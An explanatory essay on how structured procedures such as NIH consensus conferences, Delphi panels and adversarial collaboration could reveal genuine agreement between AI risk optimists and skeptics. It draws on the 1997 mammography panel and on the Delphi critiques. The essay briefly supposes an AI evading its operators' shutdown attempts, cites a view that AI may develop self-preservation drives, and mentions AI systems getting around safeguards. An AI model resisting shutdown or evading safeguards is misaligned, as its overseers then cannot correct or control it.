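# Finding real agreement between AI risk optimists and skeptics: consensus conferences, Delphi panels and adversarial collaboration

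## What counts as real agreement, and who disagrees about AI risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems drive humanity to extinction or cause a collapse from which it never recovers. People who have studied AI for years disagree about how likely this is, and long public argument has not settled it. Researchers in medicine, psychology and forecasting have developed structured procedures for finding out what the two sides in long-running disputes agree on and why they differ on the rest. Since 2022, researchers have tried such procedures on AI risk.

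In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the dispute for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. By the end, the median member of the more worried group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the 0.12% given by the median member of the other group. The organizers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so this gap is probably larger than the gap between typical experts.

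### The sides, and two meanings of "skeptic"

People who think AI has a substantial probability of causing a catastrophe are the concerned side, and those who think the probability is low are the risk skeptics. Many people whom journalists call AI optimists are risk skeptics, but the labels don't match exactly, because a person can think extinction very unlikely and still expect AI to do a great deal of damage.

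A low probability estimate doesn't imply indifference either. One participant in the 2023 project, whom the organizers had placed among the skeptics, put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes when writing about the other camp. This participant was also concerned, but gave extinction by 2100 a far lower probability. Another participant saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for National Public Radio, rejected the picture of two opposing camps and described a range of competing voices. Two labels are enough to describe views on how probable a catastrophe is, but they are a poor guide to what someone thinks about regulation, jobs or the AI companies.

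"Skeptic" can also mean a capability skeptic, someone who expects AI's abilities, or its effects on the world, to grow slowly. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) take a similar view in *AI as Social Technology*. They trace the idea of a machine that quickly surpasses human intelligence to 1990s science fiction, and call it a scandal that the idea still shapes debate.

People can doubt that AI is dangerous without doubting that it will become powerful, or the reverse, although the two doubts often go together because a machine that never becomes powerful seems unlikely to overpower anyone. The risk skeptics in the 2023 project gave a median probability of 90% that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains; the concerned group gave 88%. Most of those skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts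 in scored tournaments. In a 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, slightly sooner than AI experts did, with a median of 2047 against 2050 if it arrives this century. Someone can also consistently expect progress to stall near today's level and fear that a government will hand its nuclear warning system to software too unreliable for the job.

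The two questions are only partly linked. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines an AI catastrophe as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Faster progress raised the estimate, but the median expert still thought catastrophe unlikely.

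Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but its effects to arrive more slowly, at the pace of human and organizational change. They observe that some of the AI industry's strongest critics agree with many AI chief executives that superintelligence would overcome these human and organizational limits. Believing in very powerful AI therefore doesn't show which side a person is on.

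### Four sources of disagreement

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, treat an opinion as the end of a chain of premises and sort the premises into definitions, facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and evaluations. They regard present facts and forecasts as one kind of belief in two tenses, which leaves four places where two chains can part:

1. Different meanings of a word. One person opposes "superintelligence", meaning a machine that can outwit humanity, while another defends it, meaning the AI that companies already sell.
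2. Different factual forecasts. One person expects AI systems to run a research laboratory without human help by 2035, and another expects nothing of the kind this century.
3. Different causal models. Two people expect the same system in the same year, but one thinks the first serious accident would bring rules that prevent a worse one, and the other thinks competition between companies would defeat any such rules.
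4. Different values. Two people agree that a project carries a 1% chance of catastrophe and a good chance of curing most cancers, and only one of them thinks anybody has the right to go ahead.

Sorting disagreements by type matters because each type has a different remedy. Translating terms can clear up a disagreement over definitions, new data can clear up one over facts, and a well-chosen test can clear up one over causes. More information is unlikely to help with a disagreement over values, so the parties may have to bargain.

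The example about superintelligence is realistic. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, reports that President Trump used a speech at the United Nations in September 2026 to argue for renaming frontier AI "super intelligence", a term that others in the debate use for autonomous entities that could escape human oversight. "AGI" also has conflicting definitions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, told survey respondents that it meant AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The Forecasting Research Institute required a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. An AI that surpassed the best scientists at research but exceeded that cost limit would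 meet only Field's definition, so forecasts for "AGI" from the two surveys are not directly comparable.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Even ordinary words can be misread. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, count electricity and the internet as "normal", so a reader who takes the word to mean "minor" will see a disagreement with them that does not exist.

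In practice, these sources of disagreement are often mixed together. Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected drives for self-preservation to emerge. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, so the cluster sizes are weak evidence of how common each view is in machine learning as a whole. Still, it may be hard to settle the disagreement one premise at a time, because "tool" and "agent" each combine a definition, a forecast and a causal model.

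### Three tests of real agreement

*Consensus methods for medical and health services research* (Jones and Hunter, 1995) distinguishes how far each respondent agrees with a statement from how far the respondents agree with one another. If every panel member rates a statement 5 on a nine-point scale, they agree perfectly with one another, but none of them has endorsed the statement. Both kinds of agreement are measured from ratings alone, and two people can give the same statement the same rating for unrelated reasons.

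Real agreement on a sentence therefore has to pass three tests. Both sides must mean the same thing by it. Each must also believe it in private, which is hard to check from outside because, as Koçak and colleagues caution, the reasoning people express may not be the reasoning that produced their opinion. Finally, the sentence must constrain what each side expects or would do, so that some event would surprise them both or both would rule out some course of action.

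People can approve the same wording without noticing that they understand it differently. In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", and an interagency committee revised and approved the text. Sherman Kent, who helped run the office responsible, recalls in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official then asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. When he asked his colleagues, they gave figures from 20% to 80%, according to Andrew and Michael Mauboussin in *How likely is “likely”?* (2018), so the approved wording could mean that an attack was either unlikely or likely. In a survey of analysts, the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, only 49% came within ten points of the most common reading of "serious possibility", against 81% for "good chance".

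Almost everyone in the dispute would sign the statement "AI poses serious risks", but they may not mean the same thing by it. A concerned signer may mean a one-in-five chance of extinction, while a skeptical signer may mean fraud, lost jobs and faulty medical advice. Some may also sign insincerely, since someone who privately thinks the danger is mostly hype loses nothing by signing and looks careless by refusing. The worst flaw is that the statement constrains nobody. No event in the next ten years would contradict it, and after signing, one person can still demand a halt to AI development while the other opposes any new law.

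Stronger wording does not ensure that the people who sign a statement agree about the risk. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and set that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's staff confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact, according to the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The security researcher Bruce Schneier signed, but wrote the same week in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, dangers worth taking seriously without panic. He signed sincerely, although he disagreed with the view that headlines took his signature to express. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) likewise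 accepts that AI poses serious risks to society, but questions whether extinction is as pressing as war or climate change.

Surveys have the same weakness. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The statements don't contradict each other, but a headline with only one of the figures would suggest a consensus that the other undercuts.

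Optimists and pessimists come closer to real agreement on a plainer claim, that faster AI progress before 2030 makes a catastrophe this century more likely. Both optimists and pessimists in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey wrote this when explaining their forecasts, and they gave the same reason, that speed leaves policy and society less time to adapt. The survey defined fast and slow progress. Anyone who holds this belief has to raise their forecast of catastrophe when progress speeds up, which is a modest but real constraint.

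### Cruxes and talking points

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of a larger question, called the ultimate question. An ultimate question might be whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A talking point is a reason someone gives in debate, even though learning whether it is true would not change their own view.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and sees a 50% chance that before 2030 some AI system will evade its operators' attempts to shut it down. If learning that this had happened would raise her estimate to 18%, and learning that it had not would lower it to 2%, the question is a crux for her. If she would stay at 10% either way, it is not a crux, even if she raises it often. A question that is a crux for her may not be one for her opponent.

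Calling an argument a "talking point" usually shouldn't imply bad faith. A risk skeptic might say at every debate that current AI systems still make childish mistakes. He believes it and can demonstrate it on stage. But his low forecast depends mainly on his belief that societies notice dangers and respond to them, so it doesn't change when the next systems stop making those mistakes. He chose the argument about mistakes because an audience can check it in a minute, which it can't do with a view about how societies respond. In other cases, someone has several reasons for a conclusion, each sufficient alone, so refuting one doesn't change the conclusion. Rosenberg and colleagues found that some of the most common topics in the AI debate, such as near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, did not look like strong cruxes.

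People can also leave a crux unstated. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analyzed, speakers left about 40% of their definitions and value judgments unstated, presumably because they thought them obvious.

### How a procedure can manufacture agreement

A consensus is false if the participants don't agree with the reported result, or if the agreement arose because dissenters left or gave in. This can happen without anyone cheating.

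Organizers can first influence the result when they choose the panel. Jones and Hunter note that the composition of a medical panel can change its result. Field's survey suggests how much this could matter for AI. When asked on a five-point scale whether catastrophic risks are overstated, AI safety researchers averaged 1.57 and people in industry averaged 3.57. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, but a panel drawn from either group alone would have leaned one way, and its organizers could still have called the result expert opinion.

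Vague wording can make any panel appear to agree, as "serious possibility" did, and so can a lenient scoring rule. Jones and Hunter describe a relaxed standard under which a panel agrees if all its ratings fall within any three-point stretch of a nine-point scale. On their example scale, 1 to 3 means that a treatment is not indicated and 4 to 6 means that the panelist is undecided. Ratings of 3, 4 and 5 would count as agreement, even though the panel has not said whether to treat the patient.

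People may also agree because they feel pressure to conform. One person or a coalition often dominates an open committee, and members are slow to retract what they have said in public. Anonymity helps but does not remove the pressure, because participants who see the group's answers can tell when their own differ. Some organizers ask only the outliers to justify themselves in writing, which makes dissenting more work than going along. A deadline adds to the pressure. A group that has to publish by the afternoon will soften or delete whatever it cannot settle, so the final text records what the members could draft together in the time they had.

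The loss of dissenters is the hardest to see in a final report. If six of ten panelists support a statement and three of the four opponents tire of the exercise and stop replying, support rises from 60% to 86% even though no one has changed their mind. Losing participants during a procedure is called attrition. Analysts can produce a milder version of it by recalculating agreement without the highest and lowest ratings, a check that Jones and Hunter describe. This is a reasonable way to test whether one eccentric is distorting the result, but on a small panel the eccentric may be the only member who disagrees.

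False consensus, as used here, is a defect in a group's reported result. It differs from what psychologists call the "false consensus effect", which is a person's tendency to overestimate how many other people share their view, as when a worried AI researcher assumes that most colleagues are privately worried too. Even genuine consensus can be mistaken. Jones and Hunter warn of "collective ignorance rather than wisdom".

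### Three families of method

A consensus conference is a meeting at which a panel hears evidence and issues one public statement. Jones and Hunter write that the National Institutes of Health in the United States and the King's Fund in Britain have organized such conferences, and that most researchers cannot afford to hold one.

A Delphi panel surveys experts anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, the organizers show participants how the group answered, and participants may then revise their ratings. The rounds can continue until the organizers find an acceptable degree of agreement.

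In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree jointly design a test or inquiry and agree in advance on what each outcome would mean. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, expect the test or inquiry to be decisive. Participants don't usually convert to the other side. Among those in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% found the matter too complicated for a yes or no.

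## The NIH consensus conferences in medicine, 1977–2013

From 1977 to 2013 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, held consensus conferences on disputed medical questions. New medical technologies had multiplied in the 1970s, costs were rising, and the NIH director thought researchers should help judge which technologies worked. The first conference covered breast cancer screening. According to *Between Bench and Bedside* (2018), a history of the program, the program's administrators wanted to bring new knowledge to doctors without seeming to regulate them.

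### From topic to press conference

Planning usually took 12 to 15 months and the conference itself three days. Baratz, in *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program*, written for an outside review in 1990, describes the usual sequence. One of NIH's institutes would propose a topic, and the program's office would check it against four criteria. NIH later condensed them roughly as follows:

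1. The topic matters to the health of many people.
2. A conference could clarify a controversy, or narrow a gap between what researchers know and what doctors do.
3. There is an adequate base of scientific information from which to answer the questions.
4. The outcome does not rest mainly on the panelists' subjective judgments.

The last two criteria limited the program to questions that careful readers could, at least in principle, answer from existing data.

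A planning committee of NIH staff and outside experts then wrote four to six questions and nominated the speakers and the panel. The office searched the literature on every proposed panelist to make sure none had published a position on the topic. NIH had also tried "balanced" panels, with equal numbers of advocates on each side, but replaced them with neutral ones. Baratz cites Jacoby, a former officer of the program, who reported that balanced panels tended to "degenerate into unconstructive debate".

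That choice matters to anyone who hopes to use the method on a dispute between two camps. The people who disagreed with one another came as speakers, while a dozen or so others who had taken no side had to reach agreement. The panel's statement therefore gives the conclusions of neutral listeners, and the speakers may still disagree about everything.

The speakers were experts and could be committed advocates, and NIH told planners to include opposing data where scientists differed. Each speaker talked for 15 to 30 minutes. After every hour of talks, the panel, the other speakers and an audience of 200 to 1,100 people had about half an hour for questions. The panelists had divided the conference's questions among themselves months earlier. They arrived with outlines of the points to cover, and NIH asked them not to bring finished prose.

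Testimony ended halfway through the second day. The panel then met in private until it agreed on a text, sometimes into the early hours of the morning. On the third morning the chair read the draft aloud to the speakers and the public, who could object to it. The panel revised the draft in private and met the press that afternoon. Panelists had about two more weeks to ask for changes, but most of these concerned style.

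### Effects on doctors

The program produced more than 160 statements. According to NIH's *Consensus Development Program*, professional organizations used them to write clinical practice guidelines, and many other countries set up conferences on the same model.

An evaluation by RAND, a research organization, found that the conferences were moderately successful in reaching the right doctors but mostly failed to change what those doctors did (Kanouse, Brook and colleagues, 1989, *Changing Medical Practice Through Technology Assessment*). As part of the evaluation, researchers reviewed the medical records of 2,770 patients at ten hospitals in Washington state. They compared care in the 24 months before each conference with care 13 to 24 months after it, looking at 12 recommendations from four panels, on breast cancer surgery, hormone-receptor tests in breast cancer, cesarean births and coronary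 bypass surgery.

Sherman, Potosky and colleagues (1992), in *The Consensus Development Program*, used tumor registries to study a June 1987 conference on prostate cancer. They found that the share of eligible patients receiving the recommended therapies did not grow faster after the conference than before. Comparing growth rates is useful because a treatment that was already spreading would have kept spreading without the conference, and in a simple before-and-after count that increase would have looked like an effect of the conference.

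The hospital records came from one state, and neither study could have detected an effect that took a decade to appear. But the two results are consistent, and they are not very surprising, because the doctors whose habits NIH hoped to change had taken no part in reaching the agreement. In some cases, doctors may also have been following the advice already, which is why the RAND team urged NIH to find out what they were doing before choosing a topic.

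### Agreeing by morning

Some critics thought that the planners settled too much before the panels met. Wortman and Vinokur, whose work Baratz summarizes, sorted 84 questions from conferences held between 1980 and 1982 and found only five about economics, law or ethics. With Sechrest, they later examined a conference on Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous childhood illness. The planners had left out the question of whether aspirin was linked to the disease because there was no scientific answer yet. The audience and some panelists raised it anyway, and the panel had to add a short passage about it. Within a year, another government agency had made a fairly definitive statement on the link. Wortman and his colleagues also noted that panelists and speakers were often acquaintances of NIH staff.

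Questions left off a conference's agenda could still influence its statement. At a 1983 conference on liver transplants, much depended on whether the panel called the operation experimental, since insurers were unlikely to pay for an experimental procedure. Markle and Chubin, also cited by Baratz, found that the conference barely addressed payment. They argued that payment still influenced the statement, in ways the participants did not recognize or would not admit. In *Recommendations for Program Structure*, part of the 1990 review, an Institute of Medicine committee asked NIH to address economic, social and ethical questions openly, with a second panel if necessary.

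The overnight deadline drew the most ridicule. Drummond Rennie, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1981, worried about "bland generalities". In 1990 the physician Petr Skrabanek attacked "nonsensus consensus" in *The Lancet*, arguing that people feel the need to meet for a consensus only when there isn't one.

A duty to agree by morning favors bland wording. Suppose that at two in the morning a panel is evenly split over whether patients with a mild form of a disease should take a drug. Settling the question might take another week of reading, but the panel can write in a minute that doctors "should consider the drug in appropriate patients." Everyone can sign that statement because each member can decide privately which patients are appropriate. Forceful colleagues add to the pressure to agree, which anonymous rounds in a Delphi panel are meant to reduce.

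A panel in a hurry can apparently overreach as well as produce platitudes, depending on what its members believed when they arrived. In 1984 a panel on cholesterol advised nearly all Americans over the age of two to eat less fat. Ahrens objected that the panel had stretched its evidence. It had relied on a trial in which men at high risk of heart disease took a cholesterol-lowering drug. They had 19% fewer heart attacks than men on a placebo, but no significant reduction in deaths from all causes. Another critic, Oliver, blamed the shortage of time, the panel's bias against cholesterol and the pressure to reach a consensus on a very controversial subject.

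In *Recommendations for Program Function*, the Institute of Medicine's 1990 committee advised panels to define "consensus" before they began, since it could mean anything from unanimity to a bare majority, and to report how much agreement they had reached. Otherwise readers could not tell a nearly unanimous opinion from an average of extremely different ones. The committee also suggested appointing a devil's advocate and printing well-reasoned minority opinions.

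Defenders of the program accepted some of this. Jacoby acknowledged the difficulty of giving panels freedom while making sure they produced something useful. NIH told panels they could qualify a recommendation according to the strength of the evidence, and asked them for a short section of firm conclusions. In 2006 it maintained that the statements were meant to help doctors and the public think about difficult topics, and were not practice guidelines. On that view, which had already faced a hard test in 1997, a panel that reports uncertainty has done its job.

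### Mammograms for women in their forties

In 1993 NIH's National Cancer Institute (NCI) stopped recommending routine mammograms for women in their forties. Trials had shown that screening women between 50 and 69 reduced deaths from breast cancer by about a third, but the results for younger women were less clear. When Swedish researchers reported new data, NCI's director, Richard Klausner, asked for a consensus conference. He had the program's office run it, because that office was outside NCI and he wanted to avoid any appearance of bias.

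The 13 panelists received nearly 150 papers and more than 300 abstracts, and from January 21 to 23, 1997, they heard 32 speakers in front of an audience of 1,100. The Cancer Letter's *Mammography Screening For Ages 40-49 Not Supported By Data, NIH Panel Says* (1997) describes the last day. The panel finished its draft at 3:15 a.m., and the chair, Leon Gordis, began reading it aloud at 9 a.m. Before he finished, people were standing about ten deep at the microphones, and they questioned the panel for an hour and a half. Daniel Kopans, a Harvard radiologist, complained that the panel had not mentioned two trials with statistically significant benefits, and said the draft was fraudulent unless the panel corrected it.

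Panelist David Hoel testified that the panel withdrew to revise and then had to stop for the press conference (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Mammography*, 1998). NIH had announced its 1 p.m. start time the month before.

The panel had concluded that the data did not justify recommending mammograms to all women in their forties. It said each woman should decide for herself with good information, and insurers should pay if she chose to have one. In the final version, published in NIH's *Breast Cancer Screening for Women Ages 40–49* (1997), the majority put the reduction in breast cancer deaths at 16% (confidence interval 2% to 28%). The reduction appeared only about ten years after screening began. By then many of the women had passed 50 and were having mammograms at an age when everyone agreed they were useful, so the majority could not tell whether the mammograms before or after 50 had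 reduced deaths.

About 2,500 women would need regular screening for one of them to live longer. The majority also estimated that as many as three in ten women who began annual screening at 40 would have an abnormal result within a decade. At that rate, up to 750 of the 2,500 would have at least one abnormal result, and most of those women would not have cancer.

By January 31, two panel members, the surgeon Jeanne Petrek and the radiologist Daniel Sullivan, had told The Cancer Letter that they favored annual mammograms for women in their forties (in Sullivan's case, for most of them). CancerNetwork's *NIH Consensus Development Statement Sparks Rancor* nevertheless described the panel as unanimous. Petrek resigned on February 3. She agreed that the trials did not support starting mammograms at 40 for every American woman, but she thought many women in their forties should have them. She called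 the draft one-sided and would not let her name appear on it. Sullivan stayed and wrote a minority report with the gynecologist Ruthann Zern, which NIH printed after the majority's statement.

Sullivan and Zern put the reduction in deaths at 17%, one point above the majority's estimate. They attributed it to screening women in their forties, while the majority thought later mammograms might explain it. The two sides also disagreed about ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct. Some of these cells never spread, and nobody could tell in advance which would. The majority thought finding them early risked needless treatment, but Sullivan and Zern counted it as a benefit because invasive cancers begin this way.

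They disagreed most over how much evidence a recommendation needs. The majority held that advice to an entire healthy population requires stronger evidence than advice to one patient, so a doctor could reasonably suggest a mammogram to a 45-year-old woman and still oppose a general recommendation. Sullivan and Zern replied that if the advice was right for a 45-year-old in their own families, it was right for 45-year-old women in general. Another trial could narrow the range around 16% or 17% but could not settle that disagreement. If Sullivan was right when he told senators that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to answer the panel's questions without value judgments, the topic had never met NIH's fourth criterion.

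Readers can work all this out from the minority report, but the official record omits Petrek's objections. In the foreword, the program's director wrote that two of the 12 panel members had come to disagree with the rest, and did not mention that there had been a thirteenth. Counting Petrek, three of 13 had rejected the text. The director also noted that panels had issued minority statements at only two of the previous 102 conferences. The Institute of Medicine committee had also counted two in 1990, so it seems that no panel published a dissent in the seven years after the committee urged panels to do so. Those panels may really have agreed, though the mammography panel had also looked unanimous on its last night.

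### The reaction in Washington

On February 4, before the panel had finished its statement, the Senate voted 98 to 0 for a resolution urging the NCI's advisory board to consider restoring the old guidelines. Arlen Specter, who chaired the subcommittee that funds NIH, opened a hearing the next day by saying he had "a fixed opinion" in favor of screening. He asked whether there was sufficient evidence that women in their forties would not benefit. His question reversed the burden of proof, so the same data could lead to the opposite advice. He also asked why the panel had not consulted Klausner. Hoel answered that the panelists had wanted to stay independent.

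*The New York Times* had quoted Klausner as "shocked" by the panel's conclusions, but he told *The Cancer Letter* that he had been shocked by the anger at the conference. He agreed that women should decide for themselves, but thought the draft played down the benefits and exaggerated the risks. At the Senate hearing he expressed a 15% reduction as more than 1,600 lives saved a year, which sounds very different from one woman in 2,500, although the effect is much the same.

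Klausner had also said he did not want the advisory board to push the NCI back into issuing guidelines. The board nevertheless went against the panel, and the NCI issued new guidelines that endorsed screening for women in their forties. According to CancerNetwork, the guidelines called for screening every one to two years.

It is hard to say how much outside pressure changed anyone's mind. The majority kept its conclusion but made the text more precise, adding the 16% estimate and its range, and described the danger from radiation more cautiously. Some of the criticism therefore probably improved the statement. Petrek and Sullivan had stated their views before the Senate voted, so the senators did not cause their dissents, though the angry audience might have encouraged them. I find no sign in their remarks that they changed their minds suddenly.

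Sullivan explained that he saw the benefits of mammography every day, which suggests he had held his opinion for years. The deadline had probably hidden a disagreement that existed from the start. Barbara Rimer, who chaired the NCI's advisory board, said that digesting so much new data and writing a report overnight was "perhaps beyond the intellectual capacity of any human being".

The panel also had defenders. In CancerNetwork's *AACR Comments on Mammography Screening for Women Age 40 to 49*, the American Association for Cancer Research vouched for the panel's good faith and doubted that a single yes-or-no answer would serve women in this age group. In 2007 the American College of Physicians again advised women in their forties to make their own informed decision. Schwartz and Woloshin welcomed that advice and recalled that "all hell broke loose" the last time a major US body had offered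 it. Official advice for this age group has changed several times since 1997.

### Evidence reviews and the end of the program

The 1997 panelists had to absorb new results from the speakers while drafting. One of them, the statistician Donald Berry, pooled the results of several trials in his own meta-analysis to check that the new data had not substantially changed the overall result. Audience members asked whether he had used data that nobody had presented. In 1990, the Institute of Medicine committee had recommended that NIH arrange such analyses and grade the quality of the evidence before a panel met.

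NIH later began commissioning a systematic review for each conference. Specialists searched for all the relevant studies and assessed them by explicit methods, and the panel received the review about six weeks in advance. This gave the panelists a common set of facts and made them less dependent on whoever spoke most persuasively. They still had to make value judgments that the review could not settle, such as how many false alarms are acceptable in exchange for prolonging one life. NIH also kept the tight timetable. According to its 2006 description, panels still worked late into the second night and met reporters the next afternoon.

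By then NIH also held "State-of-the-Science Conferences" on topics where the evidence was too weak for a meaningful consensus. They followed the same procedure, but the panel's main task was to summarize what researchers knew and recommend what they should study next.

NIH retired the program in 2013, explaining that few organizations reviewed medical evidence when the program began but many now did, including the US Preventive Services Task Force and the Cochrane Collaboration. A successor program, Pathways to Prevention, looks for gaps in research.

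### Which AI questions would qualify

NIH's third and fourth criteria would rule out a consensus conference on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. No one can run a trial, there is no record of similar events to count, and forecasts depend heavily on judgments about systems that don't exist yet. Experts writing a government-mandated report on AI safety faced the same shortage of evidence. Recruiting a neutral panel would also be difficult, because a rule against published opinions would exclude many of the people who know the subject best.

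Narrower questions might qualify, such as how often current AI systems get around a particular safeguard. A panel could review published tests and report a figure that both the concerned side and the risk skeptics might accept. They could still disagree about what should follow from it, much as the mammography panel disagreed about 16% and 17%. They would differ over whether developers must prove that a system is safe before releasing it or critics must prove that it is dangerous before anyone stops the release.

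## Delphi panels: anonymous rounds, false consensus and dropout

A Delphi panel keeps its experts apart, which avoids the overnight drafting sessions of the NIH conferences. The method is common in medicine and education, and researchers recently used it to ask 272 experts about the risks of AI.

### The method RAND built

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, developed Delphi around 1950. Dalkey (1969), who helped invent the technique, names three features of it in *The Delphi Method*. Panelists answer anonymously, so nobody defers to a famous name or loses face by changing an answer. They answer in several rounds, and between rounds the organizers control what each panelist learns about the others, which prevents the digressions of a meeting. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median, so a panelist who still disagrees at the end counts as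 much as anyone else. A panel has a median whether or not its members agree, so the median by itself doesn't show the consensus that people now associate with Delphi.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of the Delphi method with four questionnaires. The organizers report the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the answers) and invite anyone outside it to defend or reconsider their answer.

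In the first experiment, Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to estimate, as if they were Soviet planners, how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They answered five questionnaires about a week apart. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and their last from 167 to 360.

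Nobody has been able to check which estimate was best. The experts also received new facts, time to think and hints about their colleagues' reasoning together, so the experiment can't show which of these narrowed the range of estimates. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, conceded that they had inevitably led the panel to some extent by choosing what information to supply.

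### Evidence on accuracy

To measure accuracy, researchers used questions with known answers, often almanac facts such as the number of farms in the United States. Dalkey reports in *Delphi* that opinions on such questions converged over the rounds and that the median moved toward the true answer more often than away from it.

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments on Delphi panels. The panels did better than simple averages of independent answers in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary meeting groups in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. These counts don't measure how large the improvement was. The review also found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, so giving a discussion some structure may matter more than using Delphi in particular.

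They also warned that the typical laboratory Delphi differs from the original design. A student who revises a guess about farms after seeing a median has a much simpler task than RAND's seven experts, who worked over several weeks.

The comparison also depends on how well the meetings were run. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, examined a frequently cited experiment by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators. The Delphi panels forecast more accurately, but the competing groups had no chair, had to spend a fixed time on each indicator, and had to state their estimates aloud. In another experiment, by Farquhar, groups that met in person did better than Delphi panels at a complicated software estimate. If many of the meetings in Rowe and Wright's count resembled Campbell's, the five-to-one ratio overstates Delphi's advantage.

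### Sackman's critique and the replies

Sackman worked at RAND, which invented the Delphi method and published his attack on it. He thought most Delphi questions were so vague that panelists answered with stereotypes. When Bell Canada sent him a questionnaire with 207 questions about future communication services in the home, he timed himself. He finished in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds a question, and told the organizer he had no confidence in his answers.

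He also doubted that expertise mattered. In an earlier Bell Canada study, 25 housewives and 26 experts gave very similar forecasts about the same subject. Sackman concluded that companies and governments should stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had validated it, though he acknowledged that he had not surveyed all its applications.

The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted much of an issue to the replies in 1975. Helmer called the critique "singularly vituperative" and blamed it on misconceptions. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were poor, but objected to judging the method by its worst users. Joseph Coates defended Delphi as a last resort for complex problems that nobody can model adequately, and valued it more for bringing out issues than for producing a reliable consensus.

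Coates's defense concedes a lot, because a procedure meant to bring out issues doesn't need to report that the experts agree. Rowe and Wright's review suggests that Sackman was too dismissive of the group's median as an estimate, but his explanation of why panels converge has held up better.

### Convergence without learning

Sackman compared Delphi with a 1930s experiment in which Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room with a fixed point of light. Such a light appears to drift because the eye has nothing to compare it with. When people were alone, they gave widely different estimates of how far the light moved. When they could hear one another, their estimates converged within about three sessions, although the light had never moved.

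Sackman reports similar results from Dalkey himself, whose panelists converged as much when they saw only the group's medians as when they also saw one another's reasons. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran then tested what made answers more accurate in *The Delphi Method, IV* (1970). Telling panelists exactly where they stood in the group helped no more than showing them the median and quartiles, but giving them a relevant fact significantly improved their numerical accuracy. So a panel can converge with very little information, but it may need new information to become more accurate.

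A small example shows why the difference is hard to see in the results. Suppose five panelists estimate a quantity at 90, 100, 110, 300 and 400. The organizers report the median, 110, and the two highest panelists move to it. The spread shrinks from 310 to 20, and the average falls from 200 to 104. The panel looks equally united whether the true figure is 100, in which case its average has become much more accurate, or 350, in which case the two highest panelists have abandoned the best estimates.

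The procedure helps when the panelists who know least are the ones who change their answers, but it doesn't guarantee this. In *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer found only sketchy evidence that confident panelists stuck to their answers. In the same book, Mulgrave and Ducanis tested 98 graduate students, mostly schoolteachers. They expected the more dogmatic students to change their answers less, but those students changed them more. Mulgrave and Ducanis suggested that dogmatic people look for an authority, and that the median is the nearest thing to one in a Delphi.

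Fatigue may push in the same direction. Sackman observed that by the third or fourth round a holdout threatens everyone with another tedious questionnaire.

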